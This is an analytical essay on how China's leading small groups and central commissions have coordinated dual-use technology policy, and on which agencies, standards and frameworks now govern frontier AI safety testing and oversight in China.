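# How China's central coordination bodies have governed dual-use technology risks, and what this suggests for frontier AI

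## How China's central coordination bodies work

Computer networks, nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and satellites are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian benefits and military or otherwise harmful uses. In China, several ministries, the armed forces and the security services share responsibility for each of them. Since 1958 the Chinese Communist Party has handled problems of this kind through small committees of senior officials that rank above the ministries. The best known are the leading small groups and the central commissions. They are part of the party-state, the combined system of Party and government organs in which the Party organs make the decisions.

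Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a newer problem similar to that of older dual-use technologies. As far as public sources show, by autumn 2026 China had no single body that could both test such models for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond to the results. Some analysts expect existing regulators to take on the job, some argue for a dedicated national AI authority, and some expect the Party's security leadership to take charge. China's record with older dual-use technologies is relevant to all three views, but readers need to know what a coordination body can make a ministry do to understand that record.

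### Why ministries get stuck

Every Chinese public organ has a formal bureaucratic rank, called its grade. Ministries and provinces have the same rank, and organs of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A ministry therefore cannot overrule another ministry or instruct a province. Disputes between them go to someone who outranks both sides or remain unresolved.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of bargaining among Chinese government agencies in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy policy, including offshore oil, coal, and the Three Gorges Dam, which Chinese planners had been arguing about since the 1950s. They found that authority just below the top leaders was split among agencies, each with its own budget, mission, and reasons to refuse. Large projects moved forward when someone had bargained with enough of these agencies to win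 their agreement. Lieberthal later called this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism", a term still in use. The pattern persisted when Xi Jinping took over the Party in 2012. *Xi's Signature Governance Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gridlock in which the bureaucracy and entrenched interest groups blocked new initiatives or weakened them.

The State Council, China's cabinet, settles many disputes between ministries, since its premier and vice-premiers all outrank ministers. But a handful of vice-premiers cannot sit in on every dispute, and some of the organizations involved do not answer to the State Council. The army answers to the Central Military Commission, and Party departments control propaganda and senior appointments. A problem that involves all of these has to be settled by a body that all of them obey, which in China means a Party body chaired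 by a top leader.

The chair also influences members' careers. Tsai and Zhou (2019), in *Integrated Fragmentation and the Role of Leading Small Groups in Chinese Politics*, asked how superiors control the bureaucrats under them, and Tsai (2026), in an updated chapter, *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, attributes much of that control to personnel decisions. Higher officials choose lower ones, and most chairs rank at least one grade above their group's members. When a member is considered for promotion, personnel officials ask for the chair's opinion. In a 2009 case that Tsai heard about in an interview, a retired chair objected to the promotion of an official who had ignored his orders and often missed the group's meetings. The promotion came a year late, even though other veterans supported the official. One anonymous account is weak evidence,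 but a published example is consistent with it. In 2013, a leading small group on energy saving in Guangxi, in southern China, warned members that they would face demotion and a two-year bar on promotion if they did not improve by a deadline.

### The kinds of body

A leading small group brings together the heads of the agencies concerned with an issue to decide or coordinate policy on it. One agency is the lead department and has first say over the agenda. A chair heads the group, and the chair's rank is a fair measure of how much the leadership cares about the issue.

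A central commission is a Party body for one policy field. It is more permanent and formal than a leading small group, though many commissions began as such groups. Tsai, following a 2018 Party decision, says that commissions mainly make policy, while groups mainly coordinate it. He also thinks that commissions remain leading small groups in substance. That seems right as far as their structure goes, since both have a chair, members from the agencies and an office.

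The office is a coordinating body's permanent staff, usually inside one ministry or agency, which prepares decisions and follows up on them. The Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials, revised the Party's regulation on such staff in November 2025, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025). Under Article 14, an office handles the daily work of its coordinating body and may also take on particular management duties. Article 10 forbids a Party committee to hand its own responsibilities to a working organ, so on paper the office does not make the decisions itself.

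On the government side, a 1997 State Council regulation makes the council's coordinating bodies responsible for organising work that crosses several agencies. Once the State Council approves what a body has agreed, each agency carries out its part under its own powers. In an emergency, the body can set temporary measures itself, also with State Council approval. The regulation bars the government from creating a new body where an existing agency could handle the matter, and requires an end date or closing condition for any body with a temporary task.

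The lightest form is the coordination mechanism, a standing arrangement through which agencies share a task while each keeps its own powers. It is often a regular conference that one ministry convenes. A statute can create one, as the Biosecurity Law of 2020 does. The participating agencies may all have the same rank, in which case the original problem remains, because none can give the others binding orders.

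| Body | Who chairs it | How long it lasts | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading small group | A leader who usually outranks the members | Months to decades | An office, usually in the lead department | A Party or government decision, often unpublished |
| Central commission | Xi or another top leader | Standing | An office, in a ministry or independent | Party decisions, including the reform plans of 2018 and 2023 |
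| State Council coordinating body | Usually the premier, a vice-premier or a state councillor | Standing or temporary | A ministry does the office work | The 1997 State Council regulation |
| Coordination mechanism | Often the lead ministry, as convener | Standing, with meetings as needed | Officials of the member agencies | A statute or State Council approval |

A body's name is a poor guide to its type or its place in the hierarchy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is effectively a ministry, while the State Council Food Safety Commission is a State Council coordinating body. A "leading small group" can belong to the Party or to the State Council, and the two kinds hold quite different positions in the hierarchy.

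### One decision from draft to county

Health reform in the 2000s shows the whole sequence fairly well, because it was slow and left a public record. In June 2006 the State Council set up an interdepartmental working group on the health system, led by the NDRC. The ministries agreed that patients were paying too much out of pocket but disagreed about where new money should go. The health ministry wanted to fund public hospitals and clinics directly. The ministries in charge of finance and social insurance leaned towards subsidising insurance, so that funding would depend on where patients sought care.

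Work on such a question starts in the office, whose staff gather information, make field visits and write the papers for the meeting. According to Tsai, the reports that a chair reads out are mostly the work of the office director, and they set the outline of the policy. This gives the office power, because an agency that dislikes the draft has to spend effort getting it changed.

The members then bargain, very often about funding. In November 2007 Ma Kai, then director of the NDRC, called in the health minister, the finance minister and other senior officials to discuss how to draw up health budgets. Tsai overstates the NDRC's power in describing this as a lead department using its authority to force lower-ranking ministries into a consensus. The NDRC has great influence over money and projects, but it formally ranks as a ministry, and the final reform plan did not appear until April 2009,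 about seventeen months later.

By then the reform had a new chair, Li Keqiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. The State Council had put a leading small group under him in charge of the reform in December 2008. The plan that followed put new money into both insurance and health facilities, including hospitals and clinics. There is no record of how Li settled the remaining differences. The timing is consistent with his rank having mattered but does not prove it, since a draft had already gone out for public comment that October.

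A chair's ruling does not by itself bind a hospital or a company. The ministries hold the legal powers, so they receive the decision as a list of tasks and then issue the rules, separately or jointly. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, a commentary by Hope, Johnson and colleagues for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, says that central Party bodies in general have no legal means of enforcement and no outside oversight. They rely on the office to track progress and to telephone slow ministries, send them investigation notices or visit them. A director who is close to the chair can also report in private on which department heads are delaying, and Tsai thinks that department heads fear this.

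Finally, provinces, cities and counties set up bodies that mirror the central one, with a local leader as chair and the local bureaus as members. Guangxi's energy-saving group was one of these. A central decision can therefore reach a county through a chain of committees as well as through the ministries' own branches, though each local chair also has other priorities.

### From five groups to the central commissions

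On 10 June 1958 the Central Committee announced five groups, for finance and economics, political and legal affairs, foreign affairs, science, and culture and education. Under the notice, the groups answered to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and to the Secretariat that ran its daily business. Government agencies could make suggestions, but the Party centre made the decisions.

The groups fell out of use during the Cultural Revolution, and the leadership revived them under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s. Sinopsis' *The Central United Front Work Leading Small Group* reconstructs one from this period, which handled the Party's relations with ethnic, religious and other groups outside its ranks. Xi Zhongxun, the father of Xi Jinping, led it in 1986. Its reported members included both Party and state officials, among them the minister of the Party's United Front Work Department, the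 director of the State Ethnic Affairs Commission and the secretary-general of the national political advisory body. In December 1987 the Party classed the groups as advisory bodies. Most were short-lived and tied to one task, but their number grew, and a 2017 count put the likely total at 83, with 26 under the Party and 57 under the State Council.

Xi's leadership formalized the most important of these bodies. In March 2018, the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the leading groups for reform, finance and economics, foreign affairs, and cybersecurity into commissions. The Party made each responsible for the overall design of policy in its field and for seeing it carried out. It also created new bodies with offices inside existing agencies. The commission on law-based governance has its office in the Ministry of Justice, and the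 auditing commission has its office in the National Audit Office.

The same plan abolished the leading group on maritime rights and gave its work to the foreign affairs commission. It also abolished a commission on public order and a group on "maintaining stability", and an older Party committee for political and legal affairs took over their duties. The Central Committee told provinces, cities and counties to keep their functions broadly in line with the centre's wherever central leadership was at stake, but let them arrange other matters to suit local conditions.

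Five years later the Party took over more of the government's work. *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, replaced the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Commission with a new Central Financial Commission and gave the old body's office duties to a Party office. It also created a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose role in AI is covered in a later section. This commission replaced several earlier groups, and the Ministry of Science and Technology was to do its office work. The national commission on science and technology ethics stopped being a State Council coordinating body and became an expert committee under the new commission. Provincial Party committees were to set up their own science and technology bodies. *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority*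 (2022), from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, had already described decisions moving from government bodies to Party ones under Xi.

### The 2025 rules and the next opening

On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed a regulation on the work of these central bodies, which the Party calls its decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions. The text does not seem to be public. According to Xinhua's short official account of the meeting, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), the regulation is to standardise how the Party sets up such bodies, what they are responsible for and how they operate. The Politburo wanted them to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, and to "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries".

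Foreign analysts mostly wanted to know what this meant for Xi. Hope and colleagues suggest that he may have been tightening his grip on the system, or that other leaders may have been binding him to procedure. As evidence for the second reading, they note that the account of the meeting left out the usual phrases about Xi as the Party's core and his thought as its guide. That had happened only twice before in the 28 published accounts of this Politburo's meetings. Both earlier omissions involved fairly mundane business, though, so the third looks less like a signal. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, also doubted that anyone was checking Xi and thought the rules were more likely a tool for getting his decisions carried out.

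For the handling of dangerous technology, the instruction about boundaries matters more than speculation about Xi. If officials follow it, a commission will set direction and check progress, while ministries will keep handling licensing, testing and inspections. The rules on separate offices are less clear. Under the 2017 trial version of the working-organs regulation, *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*, Party committees were not to create a separate standing office where an existing organ could take the lead or a coordination mechanism would do. The 2025 revision drops that clause. The Party may now mind new offices less, or it may have moved the restriction into the unpublished regulation on coordinating bodies, where it would fit naturally.

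China has reorganised its State Council about every five years since 1982. NPC Observer's *A Guide to 2018 State Council Institutional Reforms* (2018) lists reorganisations in 1982, 1988, 1993, 1998, 2003, 2008 and 2013, with 2018 as the eighth, and a ninth followed in 2023. The last two also reshaped the Party's own bodies, and each came a few months after a Party congress, the meeting every five years that installs a new leadership. After the congress, each plan went to a plenum, or full meeting, of the new Central Committee, and then to the national legislature. CGTN's *Review of China's structural reforms of state institutions* records the plenum's role in 2018. In 2023, Xiao Jie (2023) told the legislature in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*, an explanation of the State Council's part of the plan, that a plenum had already adopted the overall plan.

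The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027. If the pattern holds, a reorganisation plan would reach the legislature in March 2028, though nobody has announced one and the date is an extrapolation. Local changes would take longer. In 2018 the deadline for them fell about a year after the plan, and for the 2023 plan it was the end of 2024. The Party can create its own bodies sooner, because they do not need a vote of the legislature as a new ministry does. It announced the Central National Security Commission in November 2013, months after that year's reorganisation of the State Council, and founded the leading group on cybersecurity in 2014, when there was no reorganisation.

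### The Central National Security Commission

The Central National Security Commission is the Party body that sets and coordinates national security policy. The Party announced it at a plenum in November 2013, and the Politburo settled its structure in January 2014. This is probably why accounts of its founding differ. China-US Focus' *The Remodeling of Chinese Policy-Making* (2018) dates it to 2014, while Tsai counts it among the bodies that the Party founded from 2013 on. The commission answers to the Politburo and the Politburo Standing Committee. It also has some legal basis, which is unusual for a Party body. The National Security Law of 2015 assigns a "central national security leading institution" the tasks of deciding and coordinating national security work, drawing up the national security strategy and coordinating major security matters, though it does not name the commission.

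Xi Jinping has chaired the Central National Security Commission from the start. The first vice-chairs were Li Keqiang, then premier, and Zhang Dejiang, then head of the legislature. When the commission met in May 2023, official reports named three vice-chairs: Li Qiang, the premier; Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature; and Cai Qi, the director of the Central Committee's General Office, through which documents reach the leaders. Below them the commission has standing members and ordinary members, but the Party has not published a list of either. Analysts generally assume that the ministers for state security, public security and foreign affairs sit on it along with senior officers, which is a sensible guess based on who would need to be there.

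Tsai describes the commission as a coordinator of other coordinators across the security, foreign affairs and political-legal systems, each of which has its own groups. The details are out of date, because the Party abolished all the political-legal groups he lists, for public order, stability and cults, in 2018. He is probably still right about the commission's breadth. In principle, it can settle a dispute between, say, the police and the diplomats that no body inside either system could settle. Nothing public suggests that it licenses, tests or inspects anything itself.

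### Do they unify policy or add a layer?

Tsai and Zhou take their phrase "integrated fragmentation" from the political scientist Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard. In this view, the agencies still have their own interests, but the groups pull them together and leave them less room to bargain. The best examples involve forceful chairs. In 1991 Vice-Premier Zhu Rongji took over a group on "triangular debt", the chains of unpaid bills between companies. He gave the provinces a deadline by telephone, fax and cable, required those that missed it to explain themselves to him directly, and had the press report each province's progress. Tsai judges that this approach worked.

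Tsai counts the documents that central bodies reviewed under Xi. The commission on reform reviewed fifteen at its first meeting, in March 2018, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the following month. He concludes that the commission now does more than the Politburo to determine policy. But the count doesn't show which body makes the hard choices, and a single Politburo document may matter more than fifteen others.

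Other cases in the same chapter are less encouraging. Wu Yi, a vice-premier with a reputation for toughness, led a group on product quality and food safety from August 2007 to March 2008 and got results. When she retired, the group largely stopped functioning and enforcement slackened. Later that year, the public learned that infant milk powder was tainted. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao led the relief group, and some generals were reportedly reluctant to follow his orders. That account comes from an overseas Chinese news site and deserves some caution.

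Tsai explains the difference by personal prestige, which Zhu and Wu had and Wen lacked. He says Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, also lacked it. Hu chaired several groups but, in Tsai's view, failed to integrate the bureaucracy. Prestige is hard to observe except through success, so this explanation risks being circular. Wen's case has a simpler explanation, since a premier does not command the army. Wu's case is harder to explain without prestige, because the group lost its authority when she left. That makes it the more worrying case for anyone who hopes a coordination body will police a technology for decades.

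The closest thing to a systematic test is Jiang's *Leading Small Groups, Agency Coordination, and Policy Making in China* (2023), which covers 26 State Council groups formed between 2004 and 2015. Jiang examines whether agencies that sit on a group together go on to make more policy jointly, and finds that some groups coordinate much better than others, so a group's existence alone predicts little. The study covers no Party commissions, ends early in Xi's rule, and does not measure whether the joint policies work. It is still better evidence than a few anecdotes about strong personalities.

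The Party's actions support the complaint that coordination bodies add layers. In 2018 and again in 2023 it abolished groups whose work overlapped with that of other bodies, and in 2025 the Politburo told the remaining ones not to interfere in other organs' work. Each extra body means another meeting for the same ministers and another office requesting reports. But critics would have to say what should replace these bodies, because without the chair, two ministries of equal rank would be deadlocked again. It is more defensible to say that a coordination body can break a deadlock while its chair outranks everyone involved and keeps paying attention, but becomes an extra layer when the chair's attention goes elsewhere.

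Outsiders can rarely tell which of these conditions a given body is in. Alice Miller, who has studied the groups for many years, attributes the secrecy to their sensitivity as instruments of leadership, which keeps them off public organisation charts. In the Hoover Institution's *More Already on the Central Committee's Leading Small Groups*, she writes that Xi's leadership has taken some steps towards openness about who leads the groups and what they do, but that much about them remains obscure. There is still no official list, so Hope and colleagues used one from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, that omits the Central National Security Commission. Specialists also disagree about who chairs the cyberspace commission. Tsai names Xi, while Hope and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, name Cai Qi.

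The ranking of agencies within a group is also secret. In June 2014 state television broadcast a meeting of the finance and economics group, and Tsai worked out the ranking of its member ministries from where the ministers sat.

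## Who oversees advanced AI in China now

China's leaders have never published a chart of who is responsible for advanced AI, so outsiders work it out from regulations, official reports and conversations with people in the system. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* both did this in 2026, when American officials were preparing for talks with China. They broadly agree. Roughly ten agencies share responsibility, but no single agency both specialises in testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour (model evaluation) and has authority over all the fields a frontier model might affect.

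| Task | Main bodies | Where their power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Writing binding rules | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with ministries as co-signers | The rules mostly cover services offered to the public |
| Testing models | Developers, bodies under the CAC and the industry ministry, research institutes | Most testers cannot hold a model back |
| Planning and funding | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), Ministry of Science and Technology | Neither can give the CAC orders |
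| Policing | CAC, Ministry of Public Security, Ministry of State Security | They concentrate on content, networks, crime and espionage |
| Controlling exports | Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | Export rules do not govern use inside China |
| Speaking abroad | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | It cannot direct the domestic agencies |

### The CAC's rules and registration

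The CAC, which grew out of the Party's efforts to control what people see online, has led on most of China's binding AI rules. These cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions and similar services that imitate a human personality, and these took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that follows Chinese policy closely, describes the final text in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children.

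The most important rule for powerful models dates from July 2023, when the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of swaying public opinion must first assess the service's security and register it. In practice, the company runs its model against a bank of test questions and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, and the central CAC makes the final decision. The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the CAC. In its February 2024 version, TC260 asked for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers had to draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

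A model can pass such a test and still be dangerous. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years the CAC cared chiefly about "content security", which meant keeping AI from disrupting the existing controls on online content. A good score on those questions is weak evidence that the model can't help someone break into a power grid. The test also comes late, because the 2023 measures do not apply while a developer only studies a model or uses it internally. A company can therefore train a very capable system and use it in its own research before it has to register anything.

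The CAC's interests have widened over the past two years or so to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of human control and the combination of AI with biology. But this has not yet led to binding rules on the most extreme risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as in no hurry to write new binding law after its generative AI rules, and as keeping its influence through TC260's guidance instead. The later companion rule shows that the CAC will still legislate, but it covers a subject close to the regulator's usual work, the effect of online services on their users.

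### Who tests, and for whom

Outside the CAC's registration system, many institutions test AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Its research academy, CAICT, and related standards bodies test, evaluate and certify AI products. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities. The market regulator works on standards. One of its officials said in November 2026 that it had led work on 29 basic international AI standards, some of them on security and trustworthiness, and had coordinated 49 more for particular industries (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

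Research institutes do the testing closest to what frontier AI would need. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models in July 2025, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has had an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing since February 2025. Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform, and in August 2026 it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI has no power over developers, so such findings do not oblige anyone to act.

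The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who understand the models well enough to evaluate them are not the people with power. It finds the same gap in the United States, where the government's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with companies. But it considers China further behind for two reasons. Chinese testers do not seem to work inside the leading AI companies as much as CAISI's do, and they do not appear to have the links with security agencies needed to test a model under classified conditions. Both points are the Asia Society's impressions, and it would not know about any secret arrangements.

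The gap matters in practice because Chinese models already have abilities worth testing for. According to *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), a note from the risk consultancy RANE, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic, an American company, at first restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability.

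### The NDRC's unannounced job

Until 2023 the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had little to do with AI beyond building computing infrastructure. Then ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind the United States, just after the leadership had spent two years disciplining the country's technology companies. In Sheehan's account, the top leaders reconsidered the balance between control and growth and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though they never announced this.

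The evidence for the NDRC's role is uneven. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group on AI, but he says he cannot confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. He also points out that since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key regulations. Its position is weaker evidence than it looks, because by custom the NDRC is listed before the other ministries that signed the 2023 measures. The fact that it signed them at all was a change, since it had not signed the CAC's earlier rules on algorithms and deepfakes. But it did not sign the labelling rules of March 2025, which the CAC issued with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator.

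Public sources support the claim that the NDRC coordinates AI development. The State Council put it in charge of coordinating "AI+", the 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes an eight-point action plan on helping developing countries with AI, which the NDRC issued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The claim that the NDRC also coordinates the handling of AI's dangers has much less public support, and rests mostly on private conversations and on its reported hold over the association described below. The Asia Society also sees the NDRC as a rising coordinator, but says it is not mainly a technical agency and pays more attention to data centres and industrial policy than to the safety of models.

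There may be a more formal arrangement that isn't public. The Asia Society mentions a "reported" Leading Group on Semiconductor Industry Development with an office in the NDRC. The office is said to have a semiconductor unit under Xiangli Bin and an AI unit under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. Huang's position fits the rumour of a vice-chair who leads an AI working group, so the two accounts could describe the same arrangement, though they could also be unrelated. The Asia Society cites no document for the leading group, and the tasks it lists for the two units cover chip supply, hardware, computing infrastructure and coordination between agencies, but not model evaluation.

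Whatever its informal mandate, the NDRC still ranks only as a ministry and cannot give the CAC binding orders.

### The Ministry of Science and Technology

The Ministry of Science and Technology used to be at the centre of AI policy. It was probably the lead author of the national AI plan of 2017, and its expert committees wrote early principles on AI ethics that official documents still echo. In 2023 the Party made it the office of the new Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and the executive vice-premier, chairs the commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs its office.

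This brought the ministry closer to the leadership and took it further from day-to-day regulation. People in China told Sheehan that it is now meant to resemble the White House's science policy office, although it still hands out far more research money than the American office does. The ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took the lead when the government turned these into a final regulation in 2025. The Asia Society describes the commission as a strategic coordinator that helps direct large state programmes in AI, chips and data, and picks out local experiments to extend elsewhere. Anyone who wants China's leaders to understand where AI research is heading has good reason to start here, though stopping the release of a particular model would probably mean going elsewhere.

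### Police, soldiers and diplomats

The Ministry of Public Security enforces the law on AI as part of its work on cybercrime. Its cybersecurity bureau also runs the graded protection system, under which organisations must secure their networks according to how much damage a breach would do. The ministry's work overlaps with that of the CAC, which is responsible for cyberspace, and the Ministry of State Security, which is concerned with espionage and vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, publicly called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks. His call suggests that he thought no adequate system existed.

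The military can form its own opinion of a new AI model without asking a civilian ministry, because it has its own scouting groups. The science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission has run these rapid response groups since 2018 in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. They look for commercial inventions with military uses and put the makers in touch with the armed forces. Nothing public indicates that the military's assessments reach the CAC.

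The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China on AI abroad. Its arms control department coordinates AI affairs within the ministry, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI. But when China and the United States held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The delegation also included the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. The Asia Society notes that the foreign ministry has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct these agencies.

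A new dialogue with the United States will test this arrangement. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said that the two governments had agreed to discuss "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese official answering a call on this channel would need to find out quickly what had happened inside a company, which the CAC is better placed to do. The official would also need permission to tell a foreign government, which the foreign ministry is better placed to get.

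### Four lines to the top

An agency's influence depends on the leader it reports to, and the agencies that handle AI report to several different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the CAC through the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Sheehan and the Jamestown analysts name him as the commission's chair, and Sheehan says he took over from Xi. Ding Xuexiang oversees the Ministry of Science and Technology and, formally, the NDRC. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with the United States, used to run the NDRC, and his protégé runs it now. Another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees the industry ministry.

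The Asia Society believes that Xi deliberately balanced these portfolios so that no subordinate would control all of AI. His intentions are hard to establish, and the division could equally have come from assigning each part of AI policy to whoever already ran the most closely related area. Cai, whose authority here comes mainly through the Party apparatus, ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee, and Ding, who works mainly through the government, ranks sixth. If the CAC wanted to hold back a model that the NDRC wanted in use, the dispute could rise to these two men of nearly equal standing, and only Xi clearly outranks both of them in both the Party and the government.

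### How CnAISDA became a network

In 2024, a group of leading Chinese AI experts concerned about safety began pressing their government to create a dedicated body for testing advanced models. Britain and the United States had each founded such a government body, called an AI safety institute, and the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes for that November. China did not want to be left out, and foreigners working on AI policy had told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation.

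The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn. Sheehan heard that different parts of it competed to own the institute, but he does not name them. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three months after the meeting that prompted the effort. CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC.

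The association's members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT, and institutes at or close to Tsinghua University. It was backed by Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Several members test models, but according to the Asia Society, the association itself does not. Sheehan doubts that it has any power beyond what its members already had.

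The agencies may have settled for a network because they could not agree on an owner. The order of events fits this explanation, as does the fact that a network lets every institute keep its staff and its home ministry. But this account relies on what people told one researcher, and the agencies could also have chosen a network because it was cheap, needed no new government posts, and gave foreigners a body to talk to.

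No domestic successor has appeared since. In November 2026 a national ethics committee for emerging technologies began work at Fudan University in Shanghai. CGTN's *China forms new ethics body to guide emerging tech* (2026) describes it as a society of experts from different fields that will promote responsible innovation, and mentions no power to license or inspect. The World AI Cooperation Organization, also based in Shanghai, began with 29 founding countries in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first of them to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its stated work is cooperation between countries and help for poorer ones, and it does not supervise Chinese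 developers, although headlines call it a governing body. *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a German-language report on a state news portal, records that an NDRC official briefed the press on the organization's progress in November. The briefing is another public sign of the NDRC's reach, since a diplomat might have been expected to handle this subject.

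### How frontier risks entered official texts

Since 2024 Chinese officials have written about AI's dangers in ever more authoritative documents. Few of these place any duty on a company.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | Central Committee | Sets tasks for officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Advisory |
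| National emergency plan | February 2025 | Central Committee and State Council | Directs officials |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted October 2025, in force January 2026 | National legislature's standing committee | Law, but adds no duty for developers |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National legislature | Directs officials |
| AI companion rule | April 2026 | CAC and four other agencies | Binds companies |
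| Revised export catalogue | October 2026 | Ministries of commerce and of science | Draft |
| Registration before export | October 2026 | The same ministries | Binds exporters |

In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for an oversight system to keep AI safe but did not specify which agency should run it. Two months later TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework at a CAC forum. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework already included frontier risks. In February 2025 the Party and the government included AI among the hazards covered by the revised national emergency plan. TC260 later wrote guidelines on how generative AI providers should respond to incidents.

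The framework has gone furthest in describing the risks of AI. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, published version 2.0 in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduced a system for grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, stressed that the framework is not binding but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

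Part of that prediction has come true. TC260 has set up WG9, a working group on AI safety and security, and according to Sheehan the framework's list of risks now guides batches of new standards. A standard may be formally voluntary, but once the CAC uses it to judge applications for registration, a company has to meet it to launch a service. If WG9 wrote a test for whether models help with biological weapons and the CAC added it to registration, China would have compulsory testing for a frontier risk without a new law or agency. Version 3.0 of the framework came out in September 2026, but its publication did not by itself change the registration rules.

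The Cybersecurity Law's article on AI has high legal status but little effect on companies. In force since 1 January 2026, it commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It sets no testing requirements for developers and names no agency to carry out the oversight.

China has also raised frontier AI risks in its diplomacy. The State Council's information office wrote in a November 2025 arms control white paper that the dangers of combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The white paper states a position but creates no domestic obligations.

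The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, came next. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. The plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk over the whole life of an AI system through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The wording closely follows remarks that Xi made to the Politburo in April 2025. The only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It does not mention cyberweapons or loss of control, which the advisory framework covers. Alongside these safety measures, the plan calls for exploring paths to artificial general intelligence.

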